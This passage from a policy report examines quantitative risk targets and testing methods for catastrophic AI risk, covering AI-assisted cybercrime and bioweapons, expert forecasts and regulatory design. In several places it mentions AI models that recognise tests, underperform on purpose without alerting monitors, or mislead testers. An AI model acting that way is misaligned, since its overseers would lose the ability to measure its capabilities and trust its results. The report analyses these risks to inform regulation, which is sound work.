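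Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer, so that a system whose estimated risk is just below the limit falls into the stricter tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements are less certain and the possible harm is greater. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, for example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require an estimate below 1 in 100,000. This helps with honest errors, but a company that can understate its risk by a factor of ten can cancel the buffer.

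### A licence to impose risk

Setting a tolerable level of risk can look like giving developers permission to endanger people who never agreed to it. If the law allows a risk of 1 in 10,000, a developer whose system poses a risk of 1 in 11,000 can claim to have done enough.

Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already choose how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, but without saying so. Once a number is published, the public can oppose it, and a company can no longer decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate for its own product.

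The reply does not remove companies' incentive to stop reducing risk once they meet the limit. British regulators address this incentive by adding the ALARP duty, which still applies below the limit. An AI rule could do the same, although the dispute over ALARA shows that companies and governments may come to see such a duty as vague and expensive.

### No agreed value for extinction

Some AI researchers fear a loss of control that would kill everyone. Existing criteria give wildly different answers if someone extends them to an accident with 8 billion deaths:

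| Criterion | Yearly chance it would allow |
| --- | --- |
| HSE's limit for individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| ANCOLD's 2003 line for existing dams, with its floor | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch limit for individual risk near chemical plants | 1 in a million |
| HSE's point for societal risk, extended | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch line for chemical plants, extended | 1 in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros) |

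The regulators who chose these numbers were thinking of local accidents, so none of the results deserves much weight. The permitted risk at the top of the table would average 800,000 deaths a year, and the permitted chance at the bottom is so small that nobody could ever show a system met it. The criteria also leave out people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree about how much their absence matters.

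Campos and colleagues suggest that where severity is hard to measure, a rule can describe the outcome in words and limit only its probability. A regulator could then set a maximum yearly chance of losing control of an AI system without first assigning a value to human extinction. The regulator would still have to choose that maximum, and could not use cost-benefit analysis to do so, because the result would depend almost entirely on the value assigned to extinction.

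## Estimating the catastrophic risk of an AI model

Most of the disasters that a risk target for AI would cover have never happened, so analysts build a risk model instead of counting past cases. They choose a scenario, split it into steps, and estimate how often someone will attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attempt would do. They make these estimates first for attackers without AI and then for attackers who have it.

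Cybercrime is the easiest risk to try to estimate, because attacks are common enough to provide some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.

### Ransomware against small firms

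One of the nine concerns firms with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten skilled criminals breaks in through a flaw in a program that faces the internet, copies the firm's data and encrypts its systems. It then demands money to unlock the systems and keep the data private. The attack fails if any of these steps fails:

| Step | Best estimate without AI | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking in | 60% | 25–90% |
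| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a 6.4% chance of success. Murray and colleagues assume that ten gangs make 200 attempts each a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The yearly damage is then

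10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

The figure of ten gangs also rests on a series of estimates. The analysts started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40% of these gangs target firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. Other plausible percentages gave estimates from 1 to 40 gangs.

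As a check, they scaled the gangs' implied ransom income up to all ransomware attackers and got about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are encouragingly close, but the check is not fully independent because Chainalysis also supplied some of the evidence for the inputs.

### Adding AI to the calculation

Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for example, how often gangs would succeed in breaking in if they had an AI that could solve tasks up to that difficulty.

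Some inputs had no suitable benchmark. For example, the analysts used Cybench to estimate the outcome of ransom negotiations, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files. They acknowledged that neither of their two benchmarks was ideal for this.

One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

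A computer then drew a value for each input from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many thousands of times. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' estimates gave these results:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
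| AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. Neither row is directly comparable with the $102 million for attackers without AI, because that figure was calculated by multiplying best estimates without their ranges. The rows can be compared with each other, and the most likely damage nearly doubles from the first to the second. Models of late 2026 are probably closer to the second row, since OpenAI's Astra has already found and exploited previously unreported flaws.

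The nine human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of success at each step, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. The human experts disagreed with one another most about quantities. Their stated uncertainty did not consistently reflect this disagreement, because some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave narrow ranges. One expert estimated an input at only a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

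The AI of 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but their ranges were also narrower than those the analysts had used for attackers without AI. Cutting off a long tail of very high values lowers a range's average, even if nobody thinks attacks have become harder. Part of the reduction may therefore be a side effect of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

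*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, aims to extend the approach to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, where analysts have far fewer past cases to start from.

### Forecasting epidemics

Another approach is to ask people directly for the probability of a disaster, and how it would change if AI gained a certain ability. In 2025 researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about an epidemic in 2028 that people cause and that kills more than 100,000. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

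| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against users who try to get around a model's refusals and a legal requirement that companies that make DNA screen customers and orders. On these figures, they would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%.

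Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Such forecasts can therefore be wrong both about how soon AI will gain an ability and about what will happen once it has.

Forecasts can also supply inputs to a step-by-step model. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides bioterrorism into stages with six parameters. The researchers estimated the parameters by combining a forecasting survey with past attacks, interviews and comparable events from other fields.

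### Trials with novices

A trial can directly measure one link in the chain. In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

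If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent four and five people. The trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices finish, but there were too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, these counts are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a fifth of what it was without AI, or almost tripling it. The AI models in the trial are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

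Before the results were known, 77 people had predicted them. These were the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the most about the work. The groups were small and the differences between them may be partly chance, but the result raises some doubt about risk models that rely on specialists.

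The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so estimates within the middle half of the group differed by a factor of up to 200. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so this does not necessarily mean that they had become more accurate.

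Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold increase in the success rate would thus roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also has to overcome other obstacles.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier study. Experts in that study had expected the risk to rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, but AI had already done so when Active Site's forecasters gave their median of 0.3%. The participants and the exact question were different, but people may also react more strongly to an ability they are asked to imagine than to one that already exists.

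Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that AI can bring people with limited training to expert level or beyond on computer-based biology tasks. Scale AI, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI consistently did better than novices with internet search and outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks.

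The two trials' results are compatible if AI helps with knowledge and planning but novices still struggle with the manual work. A risk model based only on the computer tasks could then overstate the danger from novices, while one based only on the laboratory trial could miss the help AI gives people who already have laboratory skills.

### Evidence from incidents

Criminals and states have used AI in real attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. In a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

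Such cases are difficult to turn into a frequency. Nobody knows how many other criminals tried the same thing and failed, or how many of the 17 organisations the criminal could have broken into without AI. Companies also tend to hide successful attacks to protect their reputation, and they cannot report attacks they have not noticed.

### The weakest inputs

The number of attackers is especially uncertain for biological weapons, and a trial of novices cannot measure it. AI might also increase the number by attracting people who would never have tried without help. Suppose AI triples a group's chance of success and serious attempts rise from one a century to one a decade. The risk becomes 30 times higher, mostly because of the tenfold rise in attempts, which the trial did not measure.

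Murray and colleagues assume that criminals have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, either because they have got around its safeguards or because they use a model with public weights. An analyst could instead multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but that chance will change as attackers adapt. If a safeguard stops 95% of attackers and one who gets past it publishes the method, it may stop almost none of them until the developer repairs it. Defenders adapt too, but the risk models mostly leave this out, which could make the estimates too high.

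Copies of an AI model can share the same flaw. Suppose 10,000 copies are in use and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each year, and people can deal with them one at a time. If all the failures have a common cause, nothing happens in most years, but about once in a thousand years all 10,000 copies fail. Both cases average ten failures a year, but only the second could produce a very large disaster, and testing a single copy cannot show which case applies.

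The hardest risk to estimate is harm that a model causes in pursuit of its own aims. The analyst needs to know how often the model itself will attempt something dangerous, because there is no population of criminals to count. Tests give only a partial answer, since a model that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still behave badly in up to about 3 in 1,000 cases, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million tasks a day would lead to about 3,000 incidents.

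More tests would lower this upper limit only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use, and it might not if it can recognise a test. Tests of capability have the same problem, because Astra can do badly on purpose without alerting OpenAI's monitors. The analyst would still have to estimate whether people would notice the behaviour and stop it before it caused a catastrophe, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind to learn from.

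### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One unsolved problem was how to handle risk model inputs that depend on each other. The number of pairs that might be related rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Most current risk models treat inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

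This can change the result a great deal. Suppose that an attack has three steps, and an expert thinks it equally likely that an AI would give attackers a 90% chance at every step or a 10% chance at every step. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives

0.5³ = 12.5%.

But if the AI is equally good or bad at all three steps, the chance of success is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

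almost three times as high. Murray and colleagues' simulation accounts for some of this by taking all the inputs in each run from the same expert.

The participants also worried about scenarios that nobody models. A developer who adds up the risk from nine scenarios leaves out the risk from a tenth, so many current estimates may be closer to a minimum than to the total risk. Modelling each scenario in more detail does not solve this, and when the data are poor, it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

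Risk models are also hard to check. Insurers can compare their flood models with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the purpose of the estimate is to prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a risk model in trials like Active Site's and vary each input to see which ones affect the result most, but neither method shows that the overall risk estimate is right. Comparisons with attackers who do not use AI will also become harder as AI becomes an ordinary tool.

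The participants disagreed about using simulated experts. Simulated experts are cheap and available in any number, while few people know both AI and a field such as virology. But developers would be using AI to estimate the danger of AI, and a more capable system might bias its answers. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to test such estimates further and combine them with human oversight.

Some unsolved questions were about institutions. Several participants thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk models and that outside evaluators should be able to challenge them with independent information. An organisation that advises a developer should not later audit the same work. Developers might need legal protection before they disclose a danger they cannot yet prevent. Participants generally preferred to update a risk model when something important changes, such as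 the release of a much more capable AI, rather than only at fixed intervals.

### What a rough estimate can decide

Even a rough risk model can help people decide where to act. In the ransomware model, keeping contact with the malware already succeeds 90% of the time, so an AI that made this step certain would increase the damage by only 11%. An AI that made running malicious code certain would double the damage. If the model has the steps right, defenders can use this comparison without knowing whether there are 1 or 40 gangs. A biosecurity official who doubts the 1.25% forecast can still ask why the experts expected DNA screening and better AI safeguards to remove most of the added risk.

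A written model can also expose disagreements about facts, not only about how much risk to tolerate. Two experts whose risk estimates differ by a factor of ten may find that they agree on every step of the attack and disagree only about how many people would attempt it. In that case, better intelligence about attackers might settle the argument, but another benchmark would not.

A limit that decides whether a company may release a model requires much more from a risk estimate. If a law allowed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak of the size used in Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecast of 0.3% would be three times the limit. But a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at no more than a twentieth of the limit, and another quarter put it at ten times the limit or more. The decision would depend mainly on whom the regulator asked. If the regulator prescribed one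 method, as the Dutch did for chemical plants, the results would be consistent but not necessarily correct.

Jackson and colleagues note that an estimate that is too low may still be good enough to rank safeguards, but a regulator who enforces a limit may need a cautious upper estimate. Until analysts can supply one, they have a better chance of showing that a model is too dangerous than that it is safe enough. Adding missing scenarios cannot lower the total risk, so good evidence that one scenario exceeds the limit is also good evidence that the total does. But a calculated total below the limit could still rise above it once the missing scenarios are added.

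## Choosing and combining triggers and risk targets in an AI rule

A regulator who wants to limit catastrophic risk from AI has to write the rule while the risk estimates are still poor. Like any lawmaker, the regulator must also choose whether to specify in advance exactly what people must do or to state an aim and leave the details until a particular case comes up.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a command a rule if lawmakers decide its content before people act, and a standard if a court or official decides it afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A fixed standard, such as a dike height, is therefore a rule in Kaplow's terms. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to apply, because each driver has to guess what speed is reasonable and a court has to work it out again. People are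 also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

Everyone knows an AI risk target in advance, but each developer has to work out what it requires of a particular model. Whether a capability test or a risk assessment is cheaper depends on how many models the regulator will judge before the method goes out of date. Suppose a test costs $20 million to develop and $1 million to run on each model, while a risk assessment costs $2 million to set up and $4 million per model. For six models, both cost $26 million. The test is far cheaper if it stays useful for fifty models, but more expensive if it goes out of date after four. AI tests can go out of date quickly, as ExploitBench did when Astra scored 100% on it.

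### What the regulator can measure

The cheaper method works only if the regulator can tell whether a company has complied. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three things a regulator can require: a particular technology, a measured result or a planning process.

A required technology suits firms that work alike and change slowly. Britain's large petroleum sites are an example, so according to the study for HSE, a fixed distance would be enough for them. A required result suits cases where the government can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, at reasonable cost. For instance, officials can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector in the chimney.

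If firms vary and the government cannot measure the result, it can require them to analyse their own hazards, write a plan and follow it. American meat and poultry plants have worked under such a regulation since 1996. Each plant identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets a limit for each point and monitors it. Inspectors do not approve the plan beforehand, but they can check the records and find the plan inadequate.

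Catastrophic AI risk fits this description fairly well. Nobody can count the deaths from a disaster before it happens, and developers keep changing how they build models. The laws in Europe, California and New York likewise rely on frameworks that developers write. But Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can work out how to prevent harm more easily than the government can. The risk from AI depends both on the models, which developers know best, and on terrorists, whom intelligence agencies know more about.

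Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI as a whole, from self-driving cars to hiring software, is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits or uniform tests. They prefer to require risk management, and cite studies in which such requirements reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. They also accept specific requirements for well-understood risks, such as making a chatbot mention a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. Their objection about variety is weaker for a rule about biological weapons, which would cover one danger and a handful of developers, but their objection about speed still applies.

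Regulators of other dangerous industries combine these forms. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019) presents a US National Academies study of how pipelines are regulated in the United States and Canada, and offshore oil in American waters and the North Sea. All the regulators used every type of rule, including detailed prescriptions. The committee found little systematic evidence about which types work best, so the regulators' practice shows that combining them is workable, but not that it is better. The committee also pointed out that requiring a result gives a firm no extra freedom if there is only one way to achieve it. AI developers could be in that position as long as few safeguards work against the worst misuse.

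### A combined rule with invented numbers

A regulator could use a risk target to set a capability trigger, then use the trigger to decide most individual cases, which is roughly what Koessler and colleagues recommend. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Parliament decides that frontier AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Five developers share this allowance equally, so each may add

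0.0001 / 5 = 0.00002 a year, or 2 in 100,000.

The intelligence services estimate that terrorists make 0.2 serious attempts a year with each developer's models, or one every five years. A model may then add at most

0.00002 / 0.2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000,

to an attempt's chance of success. If safeguards keep the model's help from 90% of the attackers, the model itself can be ten times more helpful:

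0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The developer can release a model without special safeguards if it adds a risk of less than 1 in 10,000. A model that adds 1 in 1,000 needs safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, and one that adds 1 in 100 needs safeguards that stop 99%.

This calculation needs a probability, which company frameworks usually don't give. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework a score of 10% on the criterion of stating risk tolerance partly in probabilities.

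A company could divide its allowance further. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget that an organisation splits among a system's datasets, hardware and models, with continually updated estimates of how much each has used. Adding up the shares works if each part causes harm separately. It works less well when the harm depends on two parts together, as when a thief gets past weak hardware security to steal a dangerous model.

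### Thirty thousand trials

The developer now has to show that its model adds less than 1 in 10,000. If the true chance of success is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still compatible with n failures at the usual 95% confidence level:

p ≈ 3/n.

The developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show directly that p is below 1 in 10,000. That would take nearly 200 laboratory trials the size of Active Site's, with every participant using AI. No government would let people try to build real weapons, either.

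Computers can repeat software tests more easily, but showing that failures are rare still takes many tests. To show that a vehicle fails less than once in 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) proposes training a program to predict which starting conditions are likely to cause a failure, so that testers can concentrate on those.

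Another difficulty is that developers look at results as they come in, and an ordinary confidence limit is no longer valid if they stop testing whenever the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that allows for this. After each test, it gives an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can stop once the limit is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than the standard estimator.

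The method requires tests that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. A developer may have a good sample of what programmers ask for, but not of what terrorists will try. The limit also applies only to how often a new kind of failure occurs, so a rare failure could still be catastrophic.

### Testing the stages instead

Testers could divide the making of a weapon into stages and imitate each with harmless material. Suppose that there are four stages and that a team with AI has a 10% chance of completing each. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is

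0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If 30 trials of one stage produce no successes, the chance of success at that stage is at most about 10%. With four stages, 120 trials, 30 at each stage, could therefore replace 30,000 trials of the whole process.

The result can be too high or too low. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying upper limits compounds their pessimism. After 30 failures and with no other information, a common estimate for one stage is 1 in 32. Multiplying four such estimates gives about 1 in a million, a hundredth of the result from the upper limits. The estimate could be too low if tests use new people at every stage, because a team able to complete one stage is more likely to complete the next. Testers could reduce this problem by giving the later stages to teams that had completed the earlier ones.

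The estimate of attempts matters just as much:

| Serious attempts a year with each developer's models | Permitted addition without safeguards | Permitted addition if safeguards stop 90% | Equivalent success rate at each of four stages, without safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.6% |

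If the regulator assumes 0.2 attempts and the true number is 2, the industry can comply with the rule while adding a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the target. If the true number is 0.02, the rule holds back models that would have met the target easily.

A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts changes the permitted success rate at each stage by a factor of only 1.8. However, if a test understates the success rate at every stage by that same factor, the actual risk is ten times the estimate.

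Ziosi and colleagues describe a method from climate and disaster planning that tests a decision against many plausible futures, though its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. In this example, the regulator would compare how each possible trigger performs in all three rows of the table, instead of deriving a trigger from the middle row alone.

### Margin, early warning and review

The rule also needs a safety margin for errors in the estimates. If the regulator builds a factor of three into each of five inputs, the combined margin is 243, which nobody would have chosen deliberately. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations and recommends being "candid" instead. The regulator could therefore ask for best estimates and apply one published margin at the end. With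 a margin of ten, the best estimate for a model without safeguards would have to be below 1 in 100,000. In the four-stage test, this lowers the permitted success rate at each stage from 10% to 5.6%.

An early-warning value would give developers time to prepare safeguards, much as the Dutch alert value gives dike managers time to plan. Suppose each developer's newest model adds ten times as much risk as its model from a year earlier, and new safeguards take six months to build. The added risk grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so the warning for a limit of 1 in 100,000 should come at about 1 in 320,000.

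That corresponds to a success rate of 4.2% at each stage, and a trial with a few dozen teams could not reliably distinguish 4.2% from 5.6%. The warning would have to come from something easier to measure, such as automated tests that the developer runs throughout training. OpenAI's preset test scores would have to be lower to provide this warning, because a model that reaches them may already have reached a trigger.

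A yearly review would suit the speed of AI development better than the twelve years between reviews of the Dutch flood standards. Events such as an attack, a new developer or the release of a powerful model with public weights should also prompt an immediate review. The rule could double the safety margin whenever a review is late, to give developers a reason to want it finished on time.

Different bodies should control different numbers. Parliament would set the target of 1 in 10,000, because the target expresses how much danger the public should accept. An independent body with access to intelligence would estimate the number of attempts, and a technical regulator would update the tests. Developers could submit evidence but could not change these numbers themselves.

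### How people could game the rule

Each part of the rule gives someone an opportunity to get around it:

| Part of the rule | How someone could game it | Possible defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | A developer splits in two and claims two shares | Treat companies with the same owner as one |
| Number of attempts | Companies lobby for a low estimate, citing the lack of known attacks | Have an independent body make the estimate and explain it |
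| Stage tests | A developer trains its model on the test tasks, or recruits weak teams | Let outsiders choose secret tasks and recruit the teams |
| Safeguards that stop 90% | A developer tests them only against unskilled attackers | Pay outsiders to find ways around them, also after release |
| Safety margin | A developer understates its estimate by the same factor | Have someone else make the estimate |
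| Early-warning value | A developer tests so rarely that a model passes the warning and the trigger together | Require tests at fixed points during training |
| Review date | A developer releases a model just before the review, or holds back bad news until after it | Require prompt reporting and apply the new numbers to existing models |
| Power to change the number | Officials present a more lenient target as a technical update | Publish the effect on total risk and require a vote in parliament |

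Similar things have happened under other rules that require a result. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. An AI model may be able to mislead testers without its developer's help, as Astra could.

A company can also follow a rule honestly and still defeat its purpose. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled with the containers and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Similarly, a developer could pass the biological test by making its model refuse most questions about biology. Vaccine researchers might then switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

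### How far the comparison with dikes, plants and dams holds

Dikes, chemical plants and dams mainly endanger people who live nearby. Regulators can keep houses away from a plant, plan an evacuation and give the people at risk a vote on the rules. Distances and evacuation plans are of little use against an AI-assisted attack, which has no fixed location. The method of deriving a requirement from a tolerable number of disasters still works, but only for the developers whom the law covers. Suppose that two of the five developers are in countries without such a rule and that each adds 1 in 10,000 a year. The total is then

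3 × 0.00002 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.00026 a year,

or 2.6 times the target, although the other three comply. Parliament cannot keep to its own target without agreements with other countries.

An attacker can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards, whereas a storm does not pick the polder with the weakest dike. Suppose that, without safeguards, each of the five models would add 1 in 1,000 to an attempt's chance of success, and that terrorists make one attempt a year in total. Four developers have safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, and the fifth has safeguards that stop only 50%. If the attackers choose a model at random, the added risk is 1.08 in 10,000 a year, close to the target. If they always choose the fifth model, it is 5 in 10,000 a year.

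The Dutch save money by setting less strict flood standards where protection is expensive. If an AI regulator set less strict standards for developers whose safeguards are expensive, attackers would switch to the weakest model. The invented rule avoids this by limiting how much risk each model may add to a single attempt, so the total risk stays within the target even if every attacker chooses the same model.

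Past success is also weaker evidence of future safety against an adversary. A dike that has held back a high water will probably hold back the same level again unless conditions have changed, but a safeguard that has stopped a thousand attackers can fail against the next one if that attacker tries a new method. Dividing an accident into steps is still useful, as long as the regulator keeps revising the probabilities. American regulators of chemical plant security, who have to consider attackers, rely on mandatory planning. Coglianese and Crum attribute this choice to how much the plants differ, but a plan is also easier to revise than a fixed limit when attackers change their methods.

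Technology changes much more slowly in the older fields than in AI. The Dutch can spend years developing software, assessing dikes and correcting implausible results, because a dike changes little in that time. An AI test can be out of date before anyone has finished checking it against experience. A risk target is useful here because parliament can keep the same number while the regulator replaces the tests. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that a target avoids fixing particular safety measures in law too early. The fast pace of AI also makes early warning more important, although the warning period would be months, compared with decades for a dike.

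Finally, public bodies manage the Dutch dikes, and federal agencies own many of the American dams. Their officials may want to save money, but unlike AI developers, they do not lose customers to a rival by waiting another year. Experience with privately owned chemical plants is more relevant here, including how companies have an incentive to split up to stay under a limit.

American agencies treat risk numbers as guidelines for their own dams, but FERC is stricter with dams that other people own. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be strict, because it would be overseeing models that other people own. A developer could still write a safety case explaining why its model is acceptable despite an unfavourable risk estimate, but someone without a stake in the release would have to decide whether to accept that case.
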